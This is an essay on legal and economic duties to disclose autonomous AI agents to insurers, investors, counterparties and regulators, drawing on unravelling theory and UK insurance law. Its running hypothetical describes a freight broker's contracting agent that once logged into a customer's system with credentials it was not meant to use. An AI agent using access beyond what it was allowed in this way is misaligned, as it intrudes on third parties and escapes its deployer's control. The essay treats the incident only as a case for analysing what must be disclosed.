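# Mandatory disclosure of autonomous AI agents to insurers, investors, counterparties and regulators

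## What a firm could disclose about an autonomous agent, and to whom

A disclosure duty is a legal rule that requires one party to give another information it might prefer to keep private. Businesses have long had such duties. A company that buys insurance must tell the insurer about the risk, a company listed on a stock exchange must publish accounts and describe its main business risks, and an airline must report certain accidents to a public authority. Lawmakers wrote most of these rules without AI in mind, but the rules now matter to AI because firms have begun to give systems whole tasks and the authority to complete them without a person checking each step. If such a system makes a costly mistake, part of the loss may fall on the firm's insurer, its shareholders, the businesses it trades with or the public, and they may not have known that the system existed. Which of them the firm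 must tell, and which it should have to tell, depends on what there is to disclose.

### Agents, deployers and developers

An autonomous agent is an AI system that pursues a task by taking actions, such as sending messages, signing contracts or running code, without a person approving each one. The deployer is the firm that uses an agent in its own business. The developer, called the "provider" in European Union law, is the firm that builds the agent or the model it runs on. A counterparty is a person or firm that enters a contract or transaction with the deployer. Some companies develop the agents they deploy, but many more rent a model from one company through another company's platform.

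Researchers define "agent" in slightly different ways. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of 30 prominent agent products, uses four criteria. The system must work with little human oversight. It must pursue a high-level goal, which in practice means making at least three tool calls on its own, without step-by-step instructions. It must be able to change things outside itself, with write access to a computer and a choice of tools. It must also cope with loosely specified and unfamiliar tasks. The last criterion is unnecessary for disclosure purposes, because even a narrow agent that only signs haulage contracts can commit a firm to a bad one.

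Autonomy has to stay in the definition, but it is hard to define because it depends on how the product is configured. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of coding agents, which a user can configure to carry out many steps from a single instruction. The same product may stop for permission in one office and run unsupervised in another. A customer can therefore tell whether it is running an autonomous agent, but the developer cannot always tell from the product alone.

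### A freight broker with two agents

A hypothetical freight broker matches businesses that have cargo with hauliers that have trucks. One of its AI agents negotiates and signs haulage contracts of up to 50,000 dollars without approval. The sales team runs a second agent that senior management does not know about. The first agent once entered a customer's system with credentials it was not meant to use, but no loss followed.

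That login is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The customer might disagree, since an intruder in its system is arguably a harm even if nothing is taken. A reporting rule has to specify who decides whether an event caused harm.

Different people know different parts of this. The broker's operations staff know about the 50,000-dollar limit, and about the login if somebody read the logs. The sales team knows about its own agent. The developer may know how the model behaved in testing and how often it misuses credentials, but it did not set the signing limit and may never hear of the login. The hauliers, the insurer and the shareholders, who stand to bear much of any loss, know none of this unless somebody tells them.

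Real products have the same gap. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, a platform on which businesses assemble their own agents from templates. Breeze asks for human approval by default, but a business can let agents run in the background without it. HubSpot cannot foresee every use, and the business cannot inspect the model's behaviour. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that agents widen the information gaps between model providers, system providers and deployers, and that duties based on provider disclosure do not adequately deal with responsibility divided among so many parties. The broker's case supports this argument, since its signing limit and its stray login both arose after the provider had finished its part of the work.

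### Notice, risk and incident

The broker could make three kinds of disclosure. It could give a deployment notice, stating that an agent is in use, what the agent is allowed to do and who is accountable for it. It could make a risk disclosure, describing in advance what could go wrong. It could file an incident report after something has gone wrong or nearly gone wrong.

A firm can meet one kind of disclosure duty honestly and in full while other facts stay hidden. Suppose every message from the contracting agent to the haulier states that an AI agent is writing, that it may sign for up to 50,000 dollars, and that a named manager is responsible for it. This is a good deployment notice, but the haulier learns nothing from it about the login. Or suppose the broker is a listed company and warns shareholders that its automated systems might exceed their permissions. Shareholders cannot tell from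 the warning how many agents the broker runs, or that this has already happened once. A regulator would learn about the login from a prompt report of it, but not about the signing limit, which is probably where more of the money is at stake. None of these statements would mention the second agent, because the people who sign them don't know it exists.

Annual reports from UK companies increasingly mention AI as a risk but rarely describe harm it has caused. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify AI-related passages in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK listed companies. The share of reports that mention AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. Only 4.3% of the 2025 reports had a risk disclosure that they rated substantive, meaning it described a specific mechanism together with concrete controls, named systems or measurable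 targets. The model flagged seven reports across all years as describing past harm, and when the researchers read the flagged passages, they found that four reports described an incident that AI had caused. They warn against reading this as a low accident rate, since it "almost certainly reflects where incidents are reported". That seems right, and it means an investor would learn very little about incidents from annual reports, however diligently companies filled in the risk section.

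Legislators have mostly proposed deployment notices, and minimal ones. The AI Disclosures Project's *Disclosures. I do not think that word means what you think* (2025) criticizes most American bills on AI disclosure for only requiring firms to warn consumers that AI made some content or decision, or that they are talking to a machine. It compares these warnings to ingredient labels on food, which are sometimes useful but limited. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which the state's governor requested, treats publishing information about a system's safety and reporting adverse events after release as separate tools, arguing that even a perfectly designed safety policy will not prevent all harm. The report is about developers of the most capable models, though, and a freight broker is far downstream of them.

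### Five questions for any duty

A disclosure duty specifies who must disclose, to whom, what they must disclose, what triggers the duty, and what happens if they don't comply. Changing any one of these can change the duty's whole effect. A threshold often determines who must disclose, and Bommasani and colleagues give the computing power behind a model and its number of users as examples. A threshold on computing power would cover the developer of the broker's model but not the broker. How candid a firm can safely be depends on who receives the disclosure, because competitors and claimants' lawyers also read public filings. The AI Disclosures Project borrows an approach from accounting, in which a trusted intermediary receives some information and reveals it only to those with a right to know.

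In their usual form, which varies from country to country, the duties look like this:

| Duty | Who must tell | Whom | What | Trigger | Consequence for silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance | The business buying cover | Its insurer | Material facts about the risk | Before the policy starts or renews | The insurer may cut or refuse a claim, or cancel the policy |
| Securities | The listed company | Investors, in public filings | Material risks and some material events | The reporting calendar, or the event | Penalties, and lawsuits by investors |
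| Notice to the other side | Usually the deployer | The person or firm dealing with the agent | That an AI system is acting | First contact | A fine, or sometimes a dispute over the contract |
| Registration | Developer or deployer | A regulator | What the system is and what it is for | Before use | A fine, or an order to stop |
| Incident reporting | Developer or deployer | A regulator | An incident above a set level of seriousness | A deadline that runs from learning of it | A fine |

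"Material" means important enough to affect the decision of the person whom the duty protects, though insurance law and securities law test for it differently. Both cover every kind of business risk, so they apply to any material agent without mentioning AI. Rules written for AI, by contrast, apply only to the systems they specify. Most agents count as AI systems under the EU's AI Act, but Gardhouse and colleagues point out that most of the Act's substantive duties apply only to "high-risk" systems, and an agent may not be one. The high-risk duties are not yet in force, because the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

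### How much outsiders can see

Nobody outside the firms deploying them has a good count of autonomous agents. Even estimates of AI use in general vary widely. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared an 18% estimate from the Census survey with a 78% estimate from another survey. The lower estimate is based on equal weight for every firm, while the higher one is weighted by number of employees. Large firms adopt AI more, so both can be roughly true.

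Most figures on agent use come from surveys in which companies describe themselves. The *AI Index Report 2026* from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (Stanford HAI, 2026) reports that 88% of surveyed organisations used AI in 2025, but describes the use of agents as early. By August 2026, the consultancy McKinsey had found wider use of agents. In *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents at organisations with revenues above a billion dollars said they were scaling agents, up from 27% a year before, while the share at smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

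How much freedom these agents have is less clear. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers a VentureBeat survey of organisations that deploy autonomous agents. In August, 56% of respondents said they let agents make some changes to live systems without human review, or were preparing to within a year, down from 75% in July. Such a steep fall in one month may partly reflect differences in who responded.

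Stein counted tools rather than using surveys, collecting 177,436 that developers had published for agents under the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting agents to other software. Tools that act on the world, such as by editing a file or sending a payment, rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. This matters to anyone exposed to an agent, because an agent that can only read and reason may mislead its user but cannot delete a database. However, Stein measured use by downloads and had download figures for only about a fifth of the servers that supply the tools. The data also exclude agents that run on a company's private tools.

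The latest edition of the AI Agent Index describes 30 agent products as of 31 December 2025. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each agent and found nothing public for 135 of the 240 entries. Products for building business agents had the most gaps, with 66% of entries empty. For 21 of the 30 agents, they found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they are dealing with an AI. The business platforms generally leave that disclosure to the deployer. Six agents present themselves to websites as an ordinary Chrome browser, and only one, OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, signs its web requests so that sites can verify their origin. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* adds that developers have published a safety evaluation of the agent itself, as opposed to the model inside it, for only four of the 13 agents with the highest levels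 of autonomy. An empty entry means only that the researchers found nothing public. Companies may have run tests and kept the results private, but that leaves an insurer or counterparty with little more information than if they had run none.

Developers can see much more than investors can about how companies use AI. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at OpenAI and several universities, linked the account records of ChatGPT's business customers to workers' roles, the tasks those workers gave ChatGPT and, for listed companies, financial data. Investors in those companies don't have such records.

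Senior managers may have no such records either. If the companies that sell tools for finding unmanaged AI are right, problems like the broker's second agent are common. *Unmanaged AI poses new 'shadow agent' crisis* (Gibson, 2026) reports research by the software company Veeam in which 70% of organisations in Europe, the Middle East and Africa admitted that automated AI workflows touch sensitive data without full oversight. *Four in Five AI Tools Run with No IT Oversight, Research Finds* (Muncaster, 2026) takes the figure in its title from the security firm Reco. Both vendors benefit from alarm, and Reco's figure covers AI tools of every kind, so neither result shows how many firms have an agent that their management does not know about. The Index does not provide that number either, because it excludes agents that companies build for internal use and agents made for a single trade. It could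 therefore omit both of the broker's agents even if it lists the platform they run on.

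## Would firms disclose without a legal duty?

Firms often disclose their risks voluntarily, because a firm with a good record gains by showing it. Advocates of a mandate therefore have to explain why voluntary disclosure is not enough for AI agents. Their argument depends on four premises: outsiders lack information about a firm's agents, they would act on it if they had it, firms will not volunteer it, and a mandate costs less than it saves.

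Some outsiders who lack information about a firm's agents could ask for it. An insurer can put a question about agents on its application form, and a large customer can require answers in a contract. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, makes this point against disclosure laws, arguing that buyers who need only a few specific facts can ask for them. Grossman sees more use for a general duty where buyers don't know what to ask, as with the many possible defects of a house. Agents are more like the house, because an insurer can easily ask whether a freight broker lets an agent sign contracts, but few insurers would think to ask whether the agent has ever entered a customer's system with the wrong credentials. Some counterparties, such as a haulier with one truck, are in no position to ask at all.

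A notice that changes nobody's decision costs money and brings no benefit. Whether outsiders would act on the information depends on who they are. An insurer can raise the premium, exclude losses caused by agents or insist on a lower limit on what agents can sign. A haulier that learns it is negotiating with an agent could phone a manager before sending the truck, but if its truck is empty and the price is good, it will probably sign. Only studies of existing disclosure laws can show how often people respond.

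### Unravelling

A well-known result in economics conflicts with the premise that firms will not volunteer the information. Grossman shows that, under certain conditions, even a monopolist with a poor product will tell buyers everything. In his example, a seller of boxes that hold up to 100 apples may keep quiet about how many a box contains but may not lie. If the seller promises "at least six", a buyer can conclude that the box holds exactly six, since a seller with seven would have promised seven. If the seller promises nothing, the buyer should assume that the box is empty. Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) reaches the same conclusion about a salesman who may conceal data but not misreport it.

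Economists call this process unravelling. Suppose four firms each run an agent that could cause a one-million-dollar loss in the coming year. The chance of that loss is 1% at the safest firm and 2%, 3% and 4% at the others. An insurer charges a firm its own expected loss if the firm proves its risk, and charges every silent firm the average expected loss of all the silent firms.

If no firm discloses its risk, each pays 25,000 dollars. The 1% firm discloses because proving its risk cuts its premium to 10,000. The premium for the other three then rises to 30,000, so the 2% firm discloses and pays 20,000. The last two would each pay 35,000, so the 3% firm discloses and pays 30,000. The insurer can then infer that the remaining firm is the 4% one, so it knows every firm's risk without a law requiring disclosure.

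Proof is rarely free, though. A firm may have to pay an outside tester and a lawyer, and may reveal something useful to competitors. Suppose this costs each firm 8,000 dollars. The 1% firm still discloses, because it pays 18,000 in total instead of 25,000. So does the 2% firm, which pays 28,000 instead of 30,000. The 3% firm would pay 38,000 if it disclosed and 35,000 if it didn't, so it keeps quiet, and the insurer can't tell it from the 4% firm.

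| Chance of loss | Cost if nobody discloses | Cost if disclosure is free | Cost if disclosure costs $8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $25,000 | $10,000 | $18,000 (discloses) |
| 2% | $25,000 | $20,000 | $28,000 (discloses) |
| 3% | $25,000 | $30,000 | $35,000 (silent) |
| 4% | $25,000 | $40,000 | $35,000 (silent) |

Grossman accepts that the theorem fails when disclosure is costly, and tells readers to treat its policy conclusion with "extreme caution".

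The 3% firm would disclose if proof cost less than 5,000 dollars, so in this example a standard test or form that cut the cost to 4,000 dollars would lead it to disclose without a mandate. Warranties are another substitute for a mandate. Grossman argues that a seller who cannot cheaply prove quality can promise to pay if things go wrong, and that buyers will infer low quality if it refuses. A broker could promise to cover any loss its agent causes a haulier, who would then not need to know how reliable the agent is. This works if the broker has the money to pay and both sides can easily tell whether the agent caused the loss.

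### What a mandate would have to save

The last premise, that a mandate costs less than it saves, is harder to meet than it looks, as the same four firms show. Their premiums total 100,000 dollars whichever firms disclose, because the insurer charges for expected losses, and disclosure alone does not change those. Forcing the two silent firms to disclose would add 16,000 dollars in disclosure costs. It would also raise the premium of the firm with a 4% chance of a loss by 5,000 dollars and lower that of the 3% firm by the same amount. The mandate saves more than it costs only if it leads someone to prevent more than 16,000 dollars of expected losses. The 4% firm could do this alone by cutting its chance of a loss below 2.4%, but the safeguards would also cost money.

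A broad mandate can also make disclosures less informative. Grossman's example is the American rule that a company issuing new shares must disclose all material facts. After a bad event, buyers can sue the company for omitting something material, so companies disclose an enormous amount in advance to protect themselves. Readers then have to search through it all, and careful firms no longer stand out from careless ones. The vague passages on AI risk in many UK annual reports resemble this defensive disclosure, although some of those companies may have had nothing specific to report.

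### How people interpret silence

Unravelling also depends on the audience being suspicious. In Milgrom's model, the buyer assumes the worst about anything the salesman holds back, which is possible because the buyer can detect that something is missing. Milgrom writes that the buyer can in effect verify the statement "I have reported everything I know." An insurer cannot verify that statement about a firm's agents. The freight broker's managers could swear in good faith that they had listed every agent and still leave out the sales team's agents.

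Milgrom also considers a buyer who has time to take in only a few pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that everything else is no better than the worst of those. A deployer with a year of logs and a dozen test results could do the same on an insurer's short form. Even a sceptical insurer would learn only that the remaining results were no better than the worst one reported, so many of them could be bad.

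Real people are less sceptical of silence than Milgrom's buyer. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a simple laboratory game in which a sender chose whether to reveal private information and a receiver then acted on what the sender had or had not revealed. Senders revealed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. The researchers also asked both sides about their beliefs. How much senders withheld depended strongly on how they expected receivers to act, and those expectations were accurate on average.

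In the insurance example, the unravelling stops if the insurer is not suspicious enough of silent firms, even when disclosure is free. Suppose the insurer keeps charging silent firms 25,000 dollars, the average for all four, regardless of which firms have disclosed. The 1% and 2% firms disclose and the other two stay silent. The insurer collects 80,000 dollars against expected losses of 100,000.

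An insurer that loses money this way should eventually notice, because claims give it repeated feedback. But if losses are rare and the agents keep changing, the insurer could take years to learn what a firm's silence means. A haulier who deals with a broker's AI agent only once doesn't get that feedback. The experiment used an artificial game, so it can't show how suspicious a professional underwriter would be. It still gives some reason to worry more about hauliers and other small counterparties than about insurers.

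### Firms that do not know their own risk

Many deployers probably don't know their own risk, contrary to the assumption so far, and this weakens unravelling further. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, model firms that can pay to find out how dangerous their products are. Finding out costs more for some firms than for others, so a firm with bad news can stay silent and customers cannot tell it from one that has never looked.

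Write h for a firm's expected loss, N for silence and q for the probability that a silent firm is ignorant. When disclosure is voluntary and free, the expected loss of a silent firm settles where

E(h | N) = q × E(h) + (1 − q) × E(h | h ≥ E(h | N)).

The first part of the sum covers firms that do not know their risk, which is average, and the second covers firms that know their risk and have reason to hide it.

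Suppose each of the four firms stands for many like it, and an equal number of firms have never assessed their agents. These unassessed firms have an average expected loss of 25,000 dollars. The 1% and 2% firms disclose. Two thirds of the firms that stay silent are then unassessed, and the rest are the 3% and 4% firms, whose expected losses average 35,000 dollars. The premium for a silent firm is therefore about 28,300 dollars. The 3% firm would pay 30,000 dollars if it disclosed, so it stays silent even though disclosure is free.

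A mandate would make the 3% and 4% firms disclose, but it would also remove an ignorant firm's incentive to assess its agent. Under voluntary disclosure, an ignorant firm pays about 28,300 dollars. If it assesses its agent, it has an even chance of a good result that lowers its premium to 10,000 or 20,000 dollars, and it can withhold a bad result and keep paying 28,300. It would pay about 21,700 dollars on average, so the assessment is worth about 6,700 dollars. Under a mandate, a truly ignorant firm pays 25,000 dollars. If it assesses its agent, it must disclose the result, and its premium will still average 25,000 dollars.

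The value of the knowledge falls to zero only because the example is so simple. In Polinsky and Shavell's model, the knowledge keeps some value under a mandate because the firm can adjust its price to what it learns. A deployer that finds a fault can also fix it, for example by removing credentials that the agent doesn't need, so it has a reason to look under either rule. The direction of the effect is still plausible, and Polinsky and Shavell prove that voluntary disclosure can leave society better off overall. They do not show that it usually does, and they report that they could not find a simple description of the conditions under which each regime is better, so their paper supports only caution about mandates.

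One response is to require firms to gather information. Polinsky and Shavell note that if a government could perfectly regulate what firms find out, it should also make them disclose it. In practice, regulators know too little to do this, but some rules require specific tests, such as the rule that American bicycle manufacturers test their brakes for a 150-pound rider. A rule for agents could require deployers to keep and review logs of what each agent did, which would at least stop a firm from staying ignorant on purpose.

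### Whether the liability assumptions fit agents

The warning about mandates holds when firms are not liable for the harm their products cause. It also holds when they are liable only for negligence, meaning that they took too little care, and courts set the standard of care at exactly the right level. Every firm then meets the standard and pays nothing, so customers bear the losses as they would without liability. Under strict liability, where a firm pays for harm however careful it was, the choice between mandatory and voluntary disclosure makes no difference in the basic model, because customers know they will be fully compensated and so don't care about the risk.

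None of these settings fits agents well. Nobody can yet say with confidence how much care is right for an agent that signs haulage contracts. A deployer that isn't sure it would be cleared of negligence may prefer not to test its agent, because a claimant's lawyer could later find the results. That would make the incentive problem worse than in the model. Full compensation is also doubtful, because a deployer may go bankrupt and a haulier that loses money may never learn that an agent was involved.

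Strict liability also moves the loss to other people who need information. If the broker must pay the haulier whatever happens, the haulier can stop worrying about the agent, but the broker's insurer and shareholders have more reason to ask about it. The result that disclosure makes no difference therefore applies only to customers, and may not hold even for them. Polinsky and Shavell add that where customers can take precautions, and lose their claim if they don't, a strictly liable firm gains by telling them even unfavourable facts. Such a broker would want its customers to know that its agent sometimes tries credentials it shouldn't use, so that they could lock the agent out.

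### Information a firm already has

The worry about discouraging investigation applies only to information that a firm has to spend money or effort to obtain. Kronman (1978) uses this distinction in *Mistake, Disclosure, Information, and the Law of Contracts* to decide when a party to a contract may stay silent despite knowing that the other party is mistaken. As *Mistake in Contract* summarizes the argument, the law should protect information acquired through deliberate search and investment, because otherwise others could free-ride on it and people would stop searching. Information acquired casually needs no such protection, since a duty to share it would not discourage anyone from searching.

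The fact that a firm has deployed an agent needs no protection, because the firm learns it simply by deciding to deploy one, and it would make that decision for business reasons whatever the disclosure rule. It also already knows the agent's permissions, since somebody had to set them. But a firm that pays specialists to attack its agent and find weaknesses has made the kind of investment that Kronman wants to protect. Incident records fall in between, because the software may produce the log automatically but somebody has to spend time reading it.

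Courts have not followed Kronman's distinction on its own. Krawiec and Zeiler, in *Common Law Disclosure Duties and the Sin of Omission*, coded 466 decisions from more than 200 years and found that courts were no more likely to require disclosure of casually acquired information than of deliberately acquired information. Unequal access to the information also made no significant difference by itself. But courts were significantly more likely to require disclosure when the information was casually acquired and access to it was unequal. Information about a deployment meets both conditions, because the broker knows about its agent without trying and the haulier often has no way to find out. Krawiec and Zeiler also found that courts were more likely to require disclosure of hidden defects than of visible ones. That may count against secrecy for test results, since an agent's tendency to misuse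 credentials is a well-hidden defect.

Disclosing a deployment may cost the firm money even though learning of it did not. A haulier that knows the agent's signing limit has a good idea of how far it can push up the price. A deployment notice that left out the limit would avoid most of that cost. The firm could give the exact limit to its insurer, which needs it to price the risk and isn't bargaining over the load.

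The sales team's agent is harder to classify. The team has known about it from the start, but senior management would have to pay for a search to find it, so for them its existence is costly information. If a disclosure duty covered only the agents that senior management knew about, the broker would have a reason not to search. Covering every agent its staff had deployed would remove that reason, but the broker would first have to pay for an inventory.

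## Telling the insurer: utmost good faith and fair presentation

A business that buys insurance in the United Kingdom must tell the insurer the important facts about the risk, including any about its AI agents, even if the insurer never asks. Davey (2025) points out in *Fair presentation of the risk in the twenty-first century* that English law lets the parties to almost any other commercial contract keep what they know to themselves.

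### From *Carter v Boehm* to the 1906 Act

The duty goes back to *Carter v Boehm* (1766). Carter governed Fort Marlborough, a British East India Company post on Sumatra, and bought insurance against a foreign enemy capturing it. The French captured it, and the insurer, Boehm, refused to pay because Carter had not mentioned that the fort could not withstand a European attack or that the French were likely to attack. The judge, Lord Mansfield, reasoned that usually only the insured knows the facts needed to estimate the risk, so the insured must not withhold them. But he found for Carter, because the political situation was public knowledge and an insurer who thought the silence important should have objected before signing.

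Parliament later put the duty into the *Marine Insurance Act 1906*. Section 17 describes insurance as a contract of "the utmost good faith", meaning that each party must deal openly with the other. If one party fell short, the section originally let the other avoid the contract, which means treating it as if it had never existed. Section 18, which the Irish Statute Book reproduces, required the insured to disclose every material circumstance that it knew or ought to have known in the ordinary course of business. The common law applied the same principle of good faith to non-marine insurance.

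Avoidance was the only remedy, and Davey explains that it applied equally to innocent omissions and fraud. A firm that honestly forgot a fact that would have added a few pounds to the premium could lose an entire claim. Judges were uncomfortable with this, and Davey argues that courts become reluctant to find any breach when they consider the remedy unjust. Parliament eventually reformed mainly the remedies and left most of the duty unchanged.

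### What a business must tell its insurer

The *Insurance Act 2015* has applied to business insurance since August 2016. Section 3 requires the insured to make a "fair presentation of the risk" before the contract begins. The insured must disclose every material circumstance that it knows or ought to know or, failing that, give enough information to alert a prudent insurer to the need for further questions. Its statements of fact must be substantially correct, and its statements of expectation or belief must be made in good faith.

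The presentation must also be reasonably clear and accessible. Davey explains that Parliament added this rule to stop firms from giving insurers masses of unsorted data. A freight broker could not satisfy it by handing over a year of agent logs with the stray login somewhere in the middle.

Under section 7, a circumstance is material if it would influence a prudent insurer in deciding whether to take the risk and on what terms. This test is easy to meet. Simmons & Simmons' *The Insurance Act 2015* (2026), a law firm's review of recent cases, explains that the fact need not be decisive, as long as a prudent insurer would want to take it into account. The Act's own examples include any particular concern that led the firm to seek cover. A broker that sought AI cover because of the login would therefore probably have to disclose the login.

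Under section 4, a company knows only what its senior management or the people responsible for its insurance know. Senior management means the individuals who play significant roles in deciding how the company manages or organises its activities. Under section 6, these people also "know" anything they suspected and deliberately avoided confirming. The company ought to know whatever a reasonable search of the information available to it should have revealed, wherever in the organisation that information is held.

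The rules on actual knowledge refer only to individuals. The broker's contracting agent may keep a perfect record of the login, but the law treats the company as knowing about the login only if one of the individuals whose knowledge counts knows about it, or if a reasonable search should have found the record.

The duty to search partly addresses the concern, from Polinsky and Shavell's model, that firms will choose to stay ignorant. A deployer cannot excuse non-disclosure by saying it never opened its own logs if a reasonable search would have included them. But it only has to search information that is already available. The Act does not require a deployer to hire specialists to attack its agent. A deployer that does hire them will have to disclose any material weakness they find, so deployers still have an incentive not to test.

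An insured need not volunteer facts that reduce the risk, facts that the insurer has waived, or facts that the insurer knows, ought to know or is presumed to know. Section 5 sets out the last three:

- An insurer knows what the individuals who decide on the policy know.
- It ought to know what its other staff know and should have passed on, and what it has on file and readily available to those individuals.
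- The Act presumes that it knows common knowledge, and whatever an insurer in that line of business would ordinarily know.

Insurers' own use of AI could extend this list. Browne Jacobson's *How might AI impact fair presentation of risk in insurance?* suggests that courts might one day treat an insurer as knowing whatever a standard underwriting tool would have found in public data, though no court has yet decided this. If that happened, a broker that advertised its contracting agent on its website could argue that the insurer already knew about the agent, but it could hardly argue that the insurer knew about the signing limit or the login.

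### Remedies after 2016

An insurer has a remedy only if it can show that, with a fair presentation, it would have refused the business or set different terms. Lawyers call this inducement. What the insurer can do then depends on the insured's state of mind and on what the insurer would have done, as Schedule 1 to the Act, *Insurers' remedies for qualifying breaches*, sets out:

| Type of breach | What the insurer would have done | Effect on claims | Premium |
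|---|---|---|---|
| Deliberate or reckless | Refused, or set different terms | Insurer may avoid the policy and pay nothing | Insurer keeps it |
| Any other | Refused the business | Insurer may avoid the policy and pay nothing | Insurer returns it |
| Any other | Added or changed a term | Insurer may treat the policy as containing that term | No change |
| Any other | Charged more | Insurer may reduce the claim in proportion | No change |

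Section 14 of the Insurance Act 2015 abolished the right to avoid a policy for lack of utmost good faith. According to the Act's *Explanatory Notes*, Parliament intended good faith to remain as a principle for interpreting insurance contracts. An insurer that can prove only that it would have charged a higher premium can no longer refuse the whole claim through a general appeal to good faith.

The proportionate reduction uses a simple formula. The insurer pays X% of the claim, where

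X = (premium actually charged ÷ higher premium) × 100.

Suppose an English freight broker paid a premium of 40,000 pounds, and the insurer would have charged 60,000 had it known about the contracting agent. X is 66.7, so the insurer pays two thirds of a 900,000-pound claim, or 600,000 pounds. Under the 1906 rules it could have paid nothing. The last two remedies can apply together. If the insurer would also have made the broker bear the first 60,000 pounds of any claim, it would pay two thirds of the remaining 840,000, or 560,000 pounds.

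The formula compensates the insurer but does little to punish the broker. Leaving aside the insurer's costs and profit, a fair premium of 60,000 pounds implies expected claims of 60,000 pounds a year. The broker paid 40,000 and, after the reduction, can expect 40,000 back. If the insurer never discovers the omission, the broker gets 60,000 pounds' worth of cover for 40,000. An honest but careless broker should worry about the shortfall after a large loss, since a firm that needs insurance against a 900,000-pound loss may also be unable to pay 300,000 pounds itself.

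Some firms can avoid a reduced claim altogether. Airmic, a British association of risk managers, drafted a sample clause that lets the insured pay the missing premium after the event instead. With this clause, the broker in the example would pay another 20,000 pounds and recover the full 900,000. This is sensible protection against honest mistakes, but it leaves the broker little financial reason to search hard for AI agents before it buys the policy.

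Courts have not settled how to work out the higher premium. Davey thinks it should be the premium the two sides would have agreed, while Peter MacDonald Eggers, a leading insurance barrister, thinks it should be the premium the insurer would have wanted. If the insurer would have asked for 60,000 pounds but the broker would have bargained it down to 50,000, Davey's approach gives the broker 80% of its claim, or 720,000 pounds.

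If the insurer would have added a term to the policy, the remedy can be harsher than a proportionate reduction in the claim. Suppose that the insurer, had it known about the agent, would have required a person to approve every contract above 10,000 pounds, and that the loss came from a 45,000-pound contract that nobody approved. The broker might reply that it would have complied with the requirement. In *Delos v Allianz* (2025), the Court of Appeal did not have to decide whether such a reply works, but it was persuaded by the insurers' argument that it does not. On that view, the court reads the requirement into the policy but does not assume that the broker would have complied. The broker would probably recover nothing for that loss, even though it acted in good faith.

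### The freight broker's disclosures

The contracting agent is the easiest case, because a prudent liability insurer would surely want to know that software can commit the firm to 50,000-dollar contracts without approval. It is less certain that the insurer would have a remedy if the firm did not disclose this. Davey discusses *Niramax v Zurich* (2021), in which a waste company had not disclosed that an earlier insurer had imposed special terms on it. The insurer set its price using only the amount insured, the type of trade and the record of losses. Disclosure would have raised the premium only because a senior underwriter would have seen the file and corrected an unrelated mistake. The Court of Appeal held that this was not enough, because the non-disclosure had to be an effective cause of the terms. An insurer that prices freight brokers only on turnover and past claims would have similar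 trouble proving that an undisclosed agent mattered to its terms.

The sales team's agent raises the question of whose knowledge counts, which was central to *Delos*. Indonesia had detained a ship for anchoring in its waters without permission. The insurers refused to pay, partly because nobody had told them that the sole director of the company that owned it had faced serious criminal charges, since discontinued. The director was an outside lawyer who signed what the family behind the company told him to sign. The court held that he was not part of senior management, because he made no decisions. It also upheld the trial judge's finding that a reasonable search did not require asking him about the risk, since he knew nothing about how the family ran the ship.

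A job title therefore does not determine what the freight broker knows either. At a small firm, the head of sales may well help decide how the business runs, in which case the company knows about the second agent. At a larger firm, the case would depend on whether a reasonable search would have revealed the agent. Asking the lawyer in *Delos* would have been pointless, but the sales team is the obvious place to ask about sales software. But the court also thought it relevant that there was no evidence that other Greek shipping groups asked their nominee directors such questions. If few freight brokers ask their departments about agents, a court may excuse one that did not, though that excuse should weaken as more firms keep inventories of their agents.

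A broker might also ask and get a false answer. The Act refers to what a search "should reasonably have" revealed, which could count against a firm that made every reasonable enquiry and was misled. The Court of Appeal recognised this problem but left it undecided. It quoted the view of the Law Commission, which proposed the reform, that a firm should not be taken to know what someone withheld through negligence or fraud.

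The closest precedent for the login is *Cometsambre v Lloyd's Insurance Company*, which the Commercial Court decided in July 2026. CMS's *Commercial court upholds avoidance of insurance policy* describes the facts. A Belgian scrap metal dealer had liability cover for the ships it chartered. Between May 2020 and October 2021 it had five fires, three on ships and two in piles of scrap on the quay. None led to a claim, and the dealer renewed its policy in 2022 without mentioning them. Another fire in June 2022 produced a large claim, and the court allowed the insurer to avoid the policy.

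The dealer argued that incidents without claims were not material, that the insurer knew scrap could burn, and that the insurer had not sent a questionnaire at renewal. A deployer might try the same arguments, but the court rejected all of them. By the same reasoning, a broker could not defend its silence about the login by saying that nothing was lost. Nor could it say that everybody knows AI agents sometimes misbehave, because general knowledge about a trade does not tell an insurer about one firm's record.

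One login is a weaker case than five fires, though. CMS comments that a single isolated incident may not change an underwriter's view, whereas a cluster after a long quiet period suggests that the risk has changed. The login is probably still material, because a prudent insurer would want to know that an agent with signing authority had misused credentials. Inducement is harder to prove, because an underwriter who has never priced an agent's near misses has no similar decisions to cite as evidence. The underwriter in *Cometsambre*, who testified that he would not have renewed at any premium, could point to the low premium for such a large exposure and explain why he had kept another scrap dealer that disclosed two fires.

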